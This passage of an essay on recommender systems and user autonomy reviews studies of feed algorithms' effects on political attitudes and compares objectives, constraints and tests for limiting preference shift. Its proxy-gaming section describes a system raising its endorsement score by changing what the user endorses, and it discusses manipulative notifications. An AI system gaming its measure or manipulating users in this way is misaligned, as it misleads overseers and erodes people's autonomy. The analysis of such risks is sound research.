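In her work on transformative experience, L. A. Paul questions whether a person can weigh such changes at all. Becoming a parent, for example, can alter someone's core values, so neither the old values nor the new ones provide a neutral basis for the decision. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul argues that there is no rational basis for choices that change the self, and she did not find Pettigrew's weighting convincing. Paul suggests that a person can choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life and the new preferences would be like.

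Ten posts are unlikely to transform anyone in this sense, but several years in an online religious or political community might. If so, the essay reader's −6 and the clip fan's +14 would both be poor guides to whether she should begin. A recommender that followed Paul would ask whether she wanted to find out what deep involvement is like, instead of predicting that she would enjoy it. It would also have to record which communities had changed earlier members' values, so it could tell her that hers might change too.

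Paul has applied the same concern to "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains the objection that Paul and Sunstein later raised. If a government nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting, he may come to love the child and be glad of the nudge, but only because it changed his values. The test would approve the conversion to clips for the same reason.

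A natural repair is to require that the person approve of the change both before and after it happens. The conversion would fail this test, because the essay reader would reject it in advance. Pettigrew argues that this simple rule still gives the wrong answer in some cases. According to Carroll and colleagues, his replacement still requires approval at both times, but the person must judge by values that give some weight to her other selves. By the earlier calculation, the essay reader would approve the conversion in advance only if she gave her later self more than 80 per cent of the weight.

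Both versions imagine people answering with full information and unlimited time to think. A platform could only approximate this by asking real users. It would also have no obvious moment to ask the first question, because most changes of taste in a feed are gradual. It could ask people, when they join and every few months afterwards, which changes in their interests they would welcome, and keep the dated answers. If the essay reader had written in January that she didn't want to become absorbed in outrage clips, the platform could show her that answer in June and ask whether she still agreed.

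## Whether recommenders change what people want

Conflicts between a user's earlier and later selves are relevant to a platform only if its ranking helps change her preferences. The case for limiting preference change depends on the same assumption. Researchers have tested this assumption much more often for political attitudes than for tastes in films, music or hobbies.

A ranking could change a person's behaviour, beliefs, attitudes or lasting tastes. Suppose a feed starts showing a user more boxing. If she watches more of it because it is there, her behaviour has changed. If she comes to think boxing is safer than she thought, a belief has changed. If she comes to admire boxers, an attitude (how favourably she views something) has changed. Her lasting tastes have changed if, a year later, she still picks boxing over things she used to prefer, on a service that does nothing to promote it.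 Lasting tastes matter most under conceptions of autonomy concerned with preference change, but behaviour is by far the easiest of the four to measure.

### Ratings and viewing

Recommendations can influence how people rate what they have just watched. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, describes three laboratory experiments in which participants were shown a system's predicted rating for an item, such as a television programme, and gave their own rating straight after seeing the item. The researchers had made some predictions artificially high or low, and participants' ratings moved towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Its strength depended partly on how reliable participants thought the system was.

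These experiments measured participants' judgement of one item moments after they saw it. A high predicted rating may have made participants enjoy a programme more, or it may only have changed how they used the rating scale. Neither effect would show that they wanted more programmes of that kind a month later.

Field experiments on entertainment are far larger, but the main ones record only behaviour. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted programmes, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses a 60-day experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers, in which a control group kept an older version of the recommender. Viewing data can show that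 people choose from what they are shown, but not that their tastes have changed.

Even a lasting change in behaviour may not reflect a change in taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good, which left users more engaged after it ended. The paper attributes this to the recommender, which learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds accordingly. Users' tastes may have stayed the same while their recommendations changed.

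Recommendations may also reveal tastes that people already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure of her preferences and learns from experience, while a provider chooses what she tries. She learns most by trying one good at a time. If the provider keeps offering goods with correlated features, she learns little and can stay wrong about what she likes. For example, someone shown only three-hour subtitled films can't tell whether she dislikes the subtitles or the length. If a user plays more jazz after a month of jazz recommendations, she may have acquired a taste or discovered one. Discovering a taste threatens her autonomy much less, because it helps her act on preferences she already had.

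### Political attitudes on Facebook and YouTube

The evidence on politics is better because researchers surveyed people's attitudes as well as tracking their behaviour. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different content. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet users' political knowledge, polarisation over policy issues and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party) did not change significantly.

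*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment on 23,377 Facebook users, which also lasted three months. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out average effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The treated users were more likely than the control group to engage with the like-minded posts they did see, so their interest in such posts had evidently not faded.

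Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the main design, participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage, with four recommendations after each. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the last video, while the balanced version offered two from each side. Participants chose up to five videos in a session of 15 to 30 minutes. The slanted recommendations affected which videos they chose and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their political attitudes. In another experiment, people saw increasingly extreme videos, again without a substantial effect. Liu and colleagues say their results do not rule out effects of long-term exposure.

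Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) ran a longer experiment on people's own YouTube accounts, reported in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They recruited 2,142 frequent users for a month. For two weeks, a browser extension played balanced news videos in the background for one group, so that YouTube would recommend more news. These users watched more news, and the effect continued after the extension stopped, but their factual accuracy, polarisation and support for democratic norms did not change. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which had no detectable effect on what they watched. The lasting increase in the first group is weak evidence of a new taste for news, because the background videos remained in the viewing history that YouTube uses to make recommendations.

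### Hostile posts on X

Two experiments on X did find changes in attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that contained at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it moved flagged posts down some users' feeds and added flagged posts to others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

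The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in American polarisation, but both intervals come close to zero and they did not check whether the effect lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards. The final paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

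Nyhan and colleagues may have found no similar effect in their Facebook experiment because it hardly changed how much hostility people saw. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of their feeds. On X, flagged posts initially made up about 10.6 per cent of what people saw, and the extension cut exposure to them by 91 per cent.

About three-quarters of the participants on X said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so a ranking can apparently shift attitudes a little without people realising. Unnoticed influence is not necessarily strong, and attitudes here shifted by only 2 to 2.5 degrees out of 100.

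### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most experiments take a ranking away from people who have used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Because 24 per cent had been using the chronological feed beforehand, they could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows each effect in percentage points, relative to people who kept their original feed.

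| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

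The effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant, while none of those from switching it off are. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it on or off did not affect party loyalty or affective polarisation.

The figures imply a 95 per cent interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect of switching the algorithm off. An equal and opposite effect would have been −0.12, well outside that range. This comparison is needed because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't by themselves prove that the effects differ.

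Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. These users still see the accounts' posts if they later return to a chronological feed. The researchers found that chronological feeds would contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts for participants who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. This supports the earlier doubts about using a chronological feed as a baseline.

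Users had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as their desire for control. Attitudes also seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents. Still, this is the best field evidence that a commercial ranking can change what people think. It is less clear whether the ranking changed what they enjoy reading, because someone who follows a new account may only have discovered a writer she would always have liked.

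### What small average effects leave open

The experiments were short compared with the years people spend on these platforms. If the shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X took seven weeks and continued at the same rate, it would reach about 0.9 in a year. If people responded to a new feed and then stopped changing, the shift would stay near 0.12. Seven weeks of data can't distinguish these possibilities.

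Most participants had also used a ranked feed long before the experiment began. Frances Haugen, a whistleblower and former Facebook product manager, argued that by the time of the 2020 experiments, thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would fill even a chronological feed with problematic posts, and Meta had already introduced some of its strongest election safeguards (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Removing a ranking tests whether its effects reverse quickly, not whether they happened. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the example of a language app. If long-time users stopped for a week, they would remain about as fluent as before, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

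Another difficulty is that a ranking may affect everyone at once. Let r be 1 if a user's own feed is ranked by the algorithm and 0 if it is chronological, and let R be the share of the population with ranked feeds. Suppose her attitude shifts by

a × r + b × R

The first term is the effect of her own feed, and the second is the effect of other people's feeds, which can reach her, for instance, when friends pass on what the algorithm showed them or when politicians write angrier posts to win attention. In an ordinary trial, R is the same for both groups, so the difference in their attitudes is a. Giving the whole population ranked feeds would shift attitudes by a + b. If a were 0.02 standard deviations and b were 0.2, the trial would measure less than a tenth of the total effect.

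Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to studying blackouts by overloading a few substations. Either the grid absorbs the extra load and nobody loses power, or the blackout spreads to the control group too, so the groups look the same in both cases. They consider randomising whole networks of friends and family the only way to avoid this problem, and they know of no trial that has done it. Their argument shows that nobody has measured b, so b could be large or small. They also report studies linking the spread of internet access and social media to polarisation and hate crime, but these compare having social media with not having it, so they reveal little about ranking.

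An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 1 per cent of users changed by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could not have detected that, because its smallest detectable effect on affective polarisation was 0.019. At the time, 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month, so 1 per cent would be 2.3 million people. The researchers looked for vulnerable groups, and none of their 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. This is evidence against a large effect on groups such as people with low digital literacy, but people who are lonely or recently bereaved could still have been strongly affected if the surveys did not identify them.

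These objections make the null results weak evidence of safety, but they would apply to almost any null result from a short trial. Someone who believes that rankings transform people's tastes still needs evidence for that belief.

### Why simulations cannot supply the answer

Researchers can simulate as many years as they like and include everyone, but the results depend on rules they wrote, as in the earlier simulations of user tampering and preference shifts.

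Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, provide a clear example. Their model includes users, their friends and creators who adapt to their audiences. For a single user without friends, the rule for opinions reduces to

next opinion = (1 − λ) × [(1 − b) × current opinion + b × content] + λ × original opinion

Here λ is her stubbornness and b is the influence of recommended content. Suppose she starts at 0, λ is 0.5 and the system always shows her content at 1. Her opinion eventually settles at b/(1 + b), which is 0.09 if b is 0.1, 0.33 if b is 0.5, and 0 if recommendations have no influence. The size of the effect therefore depends directly on b, which the modeller has to choose.

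Simulation results also depend on the assumed rule for how people choose. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work in which replacing one model of choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity of consumption. Simulations would be more informative if their parameters came from field experiments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining the two this way, as researchers already do when they fit contagion models to data on the spread of misinformation.

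### A study that would settle more

A better experiment would start with people who are new to a platform, since nobody can remove the effects of years of earlier use. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before participants see a feed, researchers ask about their beliefs and attitudes. Participants also choose and rate items from a varied test set, outside the app and without any predicted ratings.
2. The platform randomly assigns whole clusters of connected people to one of three conditions. Everyone in the cluster gets the engagement ranking, nobody does, or a random half do. Those without it get a chronological feed.
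3. The experiment runs for at least a year. Every three months, participants repeat the surveys and tests with fresh items.
4. For the last two months, everyone gets the same feed, which ignores their histories and the accounts they followed during the experiment. They then take the tests again.

Comparing people within the mixed clusters would estimate a, the effect of a user's own feed. Comparing clusters where everyone has the ranking with clusters where nobody does would estimate a plus the part of b that spreads through friends. National newspapers and famous creators would still write for the ranking that most people have, so a platform would have to introduce the ranking in some countries before others to capture their response.

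The final two months address the problem in the YouTube news experiment, where the recommender's memory could be mistaken for a change in taste. If participants' choices still differed after two months of identical feeds, their tastes would be a more likely explanation. To separate changed tastes from discovered ones, researchers could ask people to predict how much they will enjoy an item, then have them watch it and rate it. A ranking that only helps people discover their tastes should make these predictions more accurate without changing the ratings much, whereas one that changes tastes should change the ratings too.

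A large company has enough users to run these trials. A trial that randomizes individuals needs about 6,300 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Randomizing clusters of friends takes more people, because friends resemble each other. With 100 people in each cluster and a correlation of 0.02 between members, the trial needs roughly three times as many, or 18,700 per group. Detecting the same effect within a vulnerable 5 per cent of users would take about 374,000 users per group, still far fewer than took part in the Netflix experiments.

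Participants in a year-long study would have to consent to a feed that might change them. Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded posts instead of increasing it, partly for ethical reasons, and planned to stop early if measures of welfare changed much more than expected. The year-long study would need a similar stopping rule, based on changes in the worst-affected participants as well as the average.

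The platform would have to give researchers a record of what appeared on each participant's screen, in what order and for how long, along with the candidate items it left out. It would also need to disclose the ranking's objective and weights, every change to them during the year, and any other experiments or emergency safeguards in force. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can alter its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Researchers would also need to know who stopped using the app and when.

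Outside researchers should control the assignment, the questions and the analysis. In the 2020 Facebook studies, the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. But Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Gauthier and colleagues avoided that problem by working without X's help, though they had to take most participants' word for which feed they had used.

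## Whether autonomy belongs in the objective, the constraints or the tests

A platform could learn from a year-long trial how its ranking affects people, but would still have to decide whether to build that effect into the objective, limit it with a constraint or only keep testing for it. This choice arises for every conception of autonomy and affects which items a user sees.

### Five items for three places

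Suppose a recommender must choose a slate of three items from five. For each item, it predicts the chance that the user will watch it, how strongly she will endorse having watched it when asked the next day (from −1 to 1), and how much showing it to her will shift her preferences. The figures are invented.

| Item | Watch probability | Next-day endorsement | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.30 |
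| B | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

Four of the conceptions give four different slates when applied as simply as possible. Expected endorsement is each item's watch probability times its endorsement, summed over the items.

| Ranking rule | Slate | Expected items watched | Expected endorsement | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch probability (engagement) | A, B, C | 2.1 | −0.18 | 0.45 |
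| Watch probability, after she asks for no items like B | A, C, E | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Watch probability × endorsement | C, E, D | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Watch probability, with total shift at most 0.30 | B, C, E | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Her request removes B, but E takes its place and shifts her preferences just as much. She still gets A, the item she would regret most, because she didn't think to mention it. The limit on shift removes A without using any information about regret, but it keeps B, which she would rather not see. If the platform applies both her request and the limit, only C, D and E remain, which is the same slate the endorsement rule picks. With other numbers, the two slates might differ.

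The endorsement rule changes the objective, while the request and the limit on shift act as constraints. A platform that used endorsement and shift only as tests would keep showing A, B and C and learn that the slate did badly on both.

### Promoting autonomy and honouring it

Promoting a value means acting so that there is as much of it as possible overall, while honouring it means making one's own conduct fit it, even if the world then contains less of it. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, where he calls honouring "instantiating", illustrates the difference with two kinds of pacifist. Quakers would not take part in violence themselves, whatever the result. Bertrand Russell wanted less violence overall, so he opposed the First World War, as they did, but not the Second.

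A video app might reduce the total amount of manipulation by using guilt-inducing notifications to draw people away from a rival app that manipulates them much more. A company that promoted freedom from manipulation would send the notifications, and one that honoured it would not. The company would face the same choice with a single user if a misleading message would frighten her into setting a screen-time limit that gave her better control of her evenings for a year.

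Putting autonomy in the objective promotes it, in the sense that a large enough gain in one place can make up for any loss in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) mentions that Robert Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" when the value is respect for rights. A constraint honours autonomy if it applies to each of the platform's actions, so that later gains can't make up for a violation.

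Where autonomy belongs depends partly on why it deserves respect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two answers the "authority view" (people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly) and the "benefit view" (respecting people's choices tends to lead to good results). Most philosophers in the field favour the authority view.

The benefit view fits naturally with putting autonomy in the objective. Many aspects of autonomy come in degrees, and a platform that only has to stay within a limit has no reason to do better. In the example, totals of 0.25 and 0.30 both satisfy the limit on shift, so the choice between them depends on engagement. With autonomy in the objective, the platform can also use every new survey answer to improve the next slate, whereas a limit affects the ranking only once the ranking reaches it. And platforms have to weigh values against each other anyway.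 Stray and colleagues give the example of inferring that a user may have a disease, which could help her but would intrude on her privacy.

Honouring a value can seem paradoxical, because it forbids a company to commit one violation now even if that would prevent several later, including some of its own. One practical answer is that the company that benefits from an exception also makes the forecast that would justify it. The notifications that supposedly free people from a rival also bring the company new viewers. A firm rule will sometimes forbid a useful act, but it protects users from self-serving predictions, which is a good reason for constraints even on the benefit view.

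The philosopher Douglas W. Portmore argues that a theory on which people should bring about the best outcome can accommodate constraints, as long as what counts as best can differ from one agent to another. A platform could similarly use an objective that penalizes its own manipulation of users much more heavily than manipulation by anyone else. Such an objective would work much like a constraint, so the two options are less distinct than they seem.

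The platform must also be able to keep any duty it is given. Any three of the five items shift the user's preferences by at least 0.25 in total, so every full slate would violate a duty to leave her preferences alone. Strict constraints work better for conduct that the platform can always avoid, such as overriding a user's exclusions or choosing items because they exploit a known weakness.

### Well-being within five limits

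Kanwal and Tran combine an objective with several constraints. Their system chooses a policy π to

maximise E[R̂(τ)]

where τ is the whole history of the interaction, including the user's changing preferences and beliefs, and R̂ is the system's estimate of her well-being over that history. They call the constraints "meta-preferences", by which they mean restrictions on how a system may change a person, whether or not she has expressed any such preference.

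| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh | Limited conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl | Limited dissatisfaction with the history when she looks back at the end |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step | A total budget and a per-step limit for the system's effect on her preferences |
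| Epistemic integrity | E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ) | No expected increase in factual error in any belief that shapes her preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | None given | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open |

Here θₜ is her preferences at time t, sₜ is her situation, bₜ is a belief and T is the final step. The factor γ, which is at most 1, can give distant conflict less weight. Each D measures a conflict or dissatisfaction, and each ε is the most of it that the designer will tolerate. Influence is the distance between her expected preferences under the policy and under a baseline policy π₀:

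Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

The two influence limits have odd consequences. Suppose a feed moves a user's preferences 0.1 away from the baseline in the first week, and they stay there. Every later week adds another 0.1 to the sum, which reaches a cumulative limit of 1 after ten weeks even though the feed caused only one change. Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to control the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at each step. The user's preferences could swing from 0.1 on one side of the baseline to 0.1 on the other in a single step without breaking a limit of 0.1. Because Δ compares averages, it could also be zero for a policy equally likely to make the user love or hate a subject.

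Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave much of the framework open. They don't fix how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction, distance or factual error, which baseline to use, or how large any tolerance should be. They suggest some candidates, such as Kendall's tau, which could measure how far the layers disagree if each one ranks the possible actions. They also think that requirements should become stricter as a system gains influence over people. They report no experiments. The reflective constraint also has the known problem of judging a history by the self that exists at its end. At present, the framework is more useful as a list of what a designer would have to specify than as something an engineer could run.

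### How penalties and limits relate

A platform could penalize each unit of preference shift instead of limiting the shift. The table shows each item's watch probability minus the penalty times its shift.

| Item | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
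| Slate | A, B, C | B, C, A | B, C, E |

A penalty of 2 changes only the order of the items, so the total shift stays at 0.45. A penalty of 4 gives the same slate as the limit of 0.30. The slate changes at a penalty of 3, where A and E have equal scores.

The penalty and the limit give the same result only for these numbers. If another user had just a 5 per cent chance of watching E, the system would show her A even with a penalty of 4, and her total shift would be 0.45. The limit would still exclude A. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain that a penalty sets the rate at which one goal is traded for another, whereas a limit sets the result itself.

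They also prove that in some problems no penalty gives the same answer as the limit. This can happen even with five items. Suppose the platform must choose three items whose endorsement figures total at least 1.1. The most engaging slate that qualifies is B, C and E. If the platform instead adds weighted endorsement to the score, it chooses A, B and C for weights below about 0.44, A, C and E for weights between about 0.44 and 0.54, and C, D and E for higher weights. No weight produces B, C and E. The only weights that satisfy the requirement reduce the expected number of items watched from 1.5 to 1.0.

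An alternative is to let the system adjust the penalty as it goes:

new penalty = old penalty + η × (total shift − limit), but never below zero

The penalty rises while the ranking exceeds the limit and falls while the ranking is within it. The step size η sets how quickly the penalty changes. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier under a requirement that one average probability be at least 70 per cent. None of 20 fixed penalties hit the target, while the self-adjusting method did so for 15 of 20 step sizes. The self-adjusting method reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the closest fixed penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed penalty.

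In the slate example, with a limit of 0.30 and η set to 8, the penalty climbs from 0 to 3.6 and then settles into a cycle in which the system shows A, B and C once, then B, C and E three times. The total shift averages exactly 0.30, but every fourth slate is well over the limit. A platform that wants to honour the limit each time has to reject such slates directly. Pettit notes that people could likewise honour a value over their lives as a whole or, more strictly, at every moment.

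Large platforms already use limits of the average kind. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a system that YouTube uses to keep secondary measures above set levels, or "guardrails". It works in a regular cycle, for example once a day:

1. For a small share of requests, it shows two randomly chosen candidate videos in prominent positions and records how people respond.
2. It uses these pairs to estimate how each measure would change if the ranking formula gave it a different weight.
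3. It picks the smallest weights that meet all the guardrails, and sets a weight to zero if the ranking already meets that guardrail without help.

In a live test, the engineers used a version of the ranking model that they knew would lower one measure. The measure fell by 13.40 per cent with a fixed weight and 2.25 per cent with the automatic one. The smaller drop was still larger than the 0.8 per cent change that routine retraining typically causes.

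The two measures in the test concerned a property of the videos and the ranking of different formats, not autonomy. The method also needs a measure that it can calculate for each item, such as whether someone liked a video. Next-day endorsement would qualify, but it isn't obvious how to calculate a change in someone's tastes over a year for a single video.

### Proxy gaming

In practice, ranking by endorsement means ranking by predicted endorsement. This allows proxy gaming, where a system improves its score on a measure without improving what the measure stands for.

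It can happen through error. Suppose the catalogue contains a sixth item, F, which is just like A except that the model wrongly predicts an endorsement of 0.6 instead of −0.4. F's score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, more than twice C's, so it goes to the top of the slate. The more items a system chooses from, the more likely an error like this will put the wrong item first.

A system that learns over many sessions could also raise the score by changing what the user endorses, as with the essay reader who came to prefer outrage clips.

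Constraints don't solve this problem, because the system has to predict those quantities too. If it estimated A's preference shift at 0.10 instead of 0.30, the total for A, B and C would appear to be 0.25 and pass the limit. Ramirez and colleagues add that a model can meet a limit on its training data and still exceed it on new data.

An outside test can catch these errors if its evidence doesn't come from the ranking's own predictions. For example, a platform might interview a sample of users a month later, using questions about the app rather than a general personality scale. The ability to catch these errors is the strongest argument for keeping at least one measure of autonomy out of the ranking.

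The measure stays useful only if nobody uses it to choose the winning design. Suppose a team surveys users of 50 equally good rankings, with a standard error of 0.05 for each ranking. The highest-scoring one will, on average, score about 0.11 too high by chance. It would be safer to use the survey only to reject rankings that do clearly badly, and to let outsiders check the final choice with different questions.

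If a company relies on tests alone, users live with a bad ranking until the results arrive and somebody acts on them. The company can also publish a poor result and change nothing. Tests therefore work best alongside a rule about what happens when a ranking fails.

### Who sets the tolerances

Limits are easier to enforce from outside than penalties. In the example, raising the limit from 0.30 to 0.45 brings back A, as does lowering the penalty from 4 to 2. Ramirez and colleagues observe that raising the limit visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering the penalty can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties are often better for soft preferences and for rough measures with no clear threshold.

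Predicted preference shift is arguably one of those rough measures. Most people can understand a requirement of 70 per cent, but few could say whether a shift of 0.30 is large. A platform could make the limit easier to understand by comparing it with how much similar users' tastes change in a month on a chronological feed, although the choice of baseline is open to dispute. It would also have to publish the limit. TikTok has not published how much repetition its feed allows.

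Philosophers face the same difficulty with threshold deontology, the view that a duty holds until the consequences of keeping it are bad enough. For example, a user who has excluded all news should probably still get a warning that her street is about to flood. Critics ask why the threshold should be in one place rather than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, the view may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own acts. Similarly, a limit that gives way whenever the gain in engagement is large enough works as a penalty.

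The exact limit does not always affect the result. Here, any limit from 0.25 up to just below 0.45 gives B, C and E, so people who disagree about whether it should be 0.30 or 0.40 would get the same result either way. A platform could publish such ranges for its real rankings.

A company whose revenue depends on engagement shouldn't set the tolerances alone. Users have the best claim to set limits that mainly concern themselves, such as which topics to exclude. But few people change their settings, so the default will apply in most cases, and someone outside the company should have a say in it. Regulators could set a minimum level of protection for children. Stray and colleagues list ways to consult the people affected, including surveys and organised deliberation, but they consider how to resolve trade-offs between values an open problem.

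Researchers can also look for the tolerance that works best. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* simulates 250 people who get suggestions for leisure outings. One version of the recommender makes a suggestion only if the estimated chance that the outing will be worth the trip reaches a threshold. The average benefit per trip was 0.05 without any recommender, 0.09 with an ordinary one, 0.21 with a threshold of 0.3 and 0.23 with a threshold of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.9, the system withheld every suggestion.

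On the benefit view, this is a sensible way to choose a tolerance, because the threshold is another setting to adjust for the best average result. It suits the authority view less well. Even with the threshold at 0.3, 31 per cent of the simulated people ended up worse off than if they had chosen for themselves, down from 40 per cent with the ordinary recommender. Another version of the system limited expected regret. The researchers based that limit on the range of regret under the ordinary recommender, so a worse recommender would lead to a more lenient limit.

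### When the constraints cannot all be met

Limits that are each reasonable can rule out every slate when a platform combines them. Suppose the user excludes items like B and the platform sets the maximum shift at 0.25. Showing A, C and E would meet her request, and showing B, C and E would meet the limit, but no three items satisfy both. The smallest possible shift without B is 0.30, with C, D and E.

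A fixed penalty would hide this problem, because the system would fill all three places however large the penalty was, and nothing would show that it had missed the target. A self-adjusting penalty would keep rising indefinitely, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful sign that a constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

The simplest solution is a shorter slate. A slate of just C and E respects her request and has a total shift of only 0.15. A feed that sometimes runs out of suitable items may be bad for business, but it does the user little harm. If the platform has to fill the slate, it needs to know which rule to relax.

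Moral philosophers have two well-known ways of handling conflicts between duties, and a platform could use both. One is to write priorities and exceptions into the duties beforehand. The platform could decide that a user's explicit exclusions take priority over its own limit on preference shift, since she has more authority over her feed than the company does. The other is to let one duty override another but require whoever breaks the weaker duty to apologize or compensate for it. The platform could tell the user that it had exceeded its limit on preference shift and offer to show her fewer items.

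Kanwal and Tran give no rule for these conflicts, and some of their formulas make them more likely. The epistemic constraint forbids any expected increase in a user's factual error, whatever the cause. If a false rumour is spreading among her friends, her expected error may rise no matter what the feed shows, and then no policy would satisfy the constraint. The coherence constraint counts all her inner conflict, including conflict from her job or family. A designer could fix both by counting only the increase over the baseline policy, as the influence limits already do, but more of the framework would then depend on choosing the right baseline.
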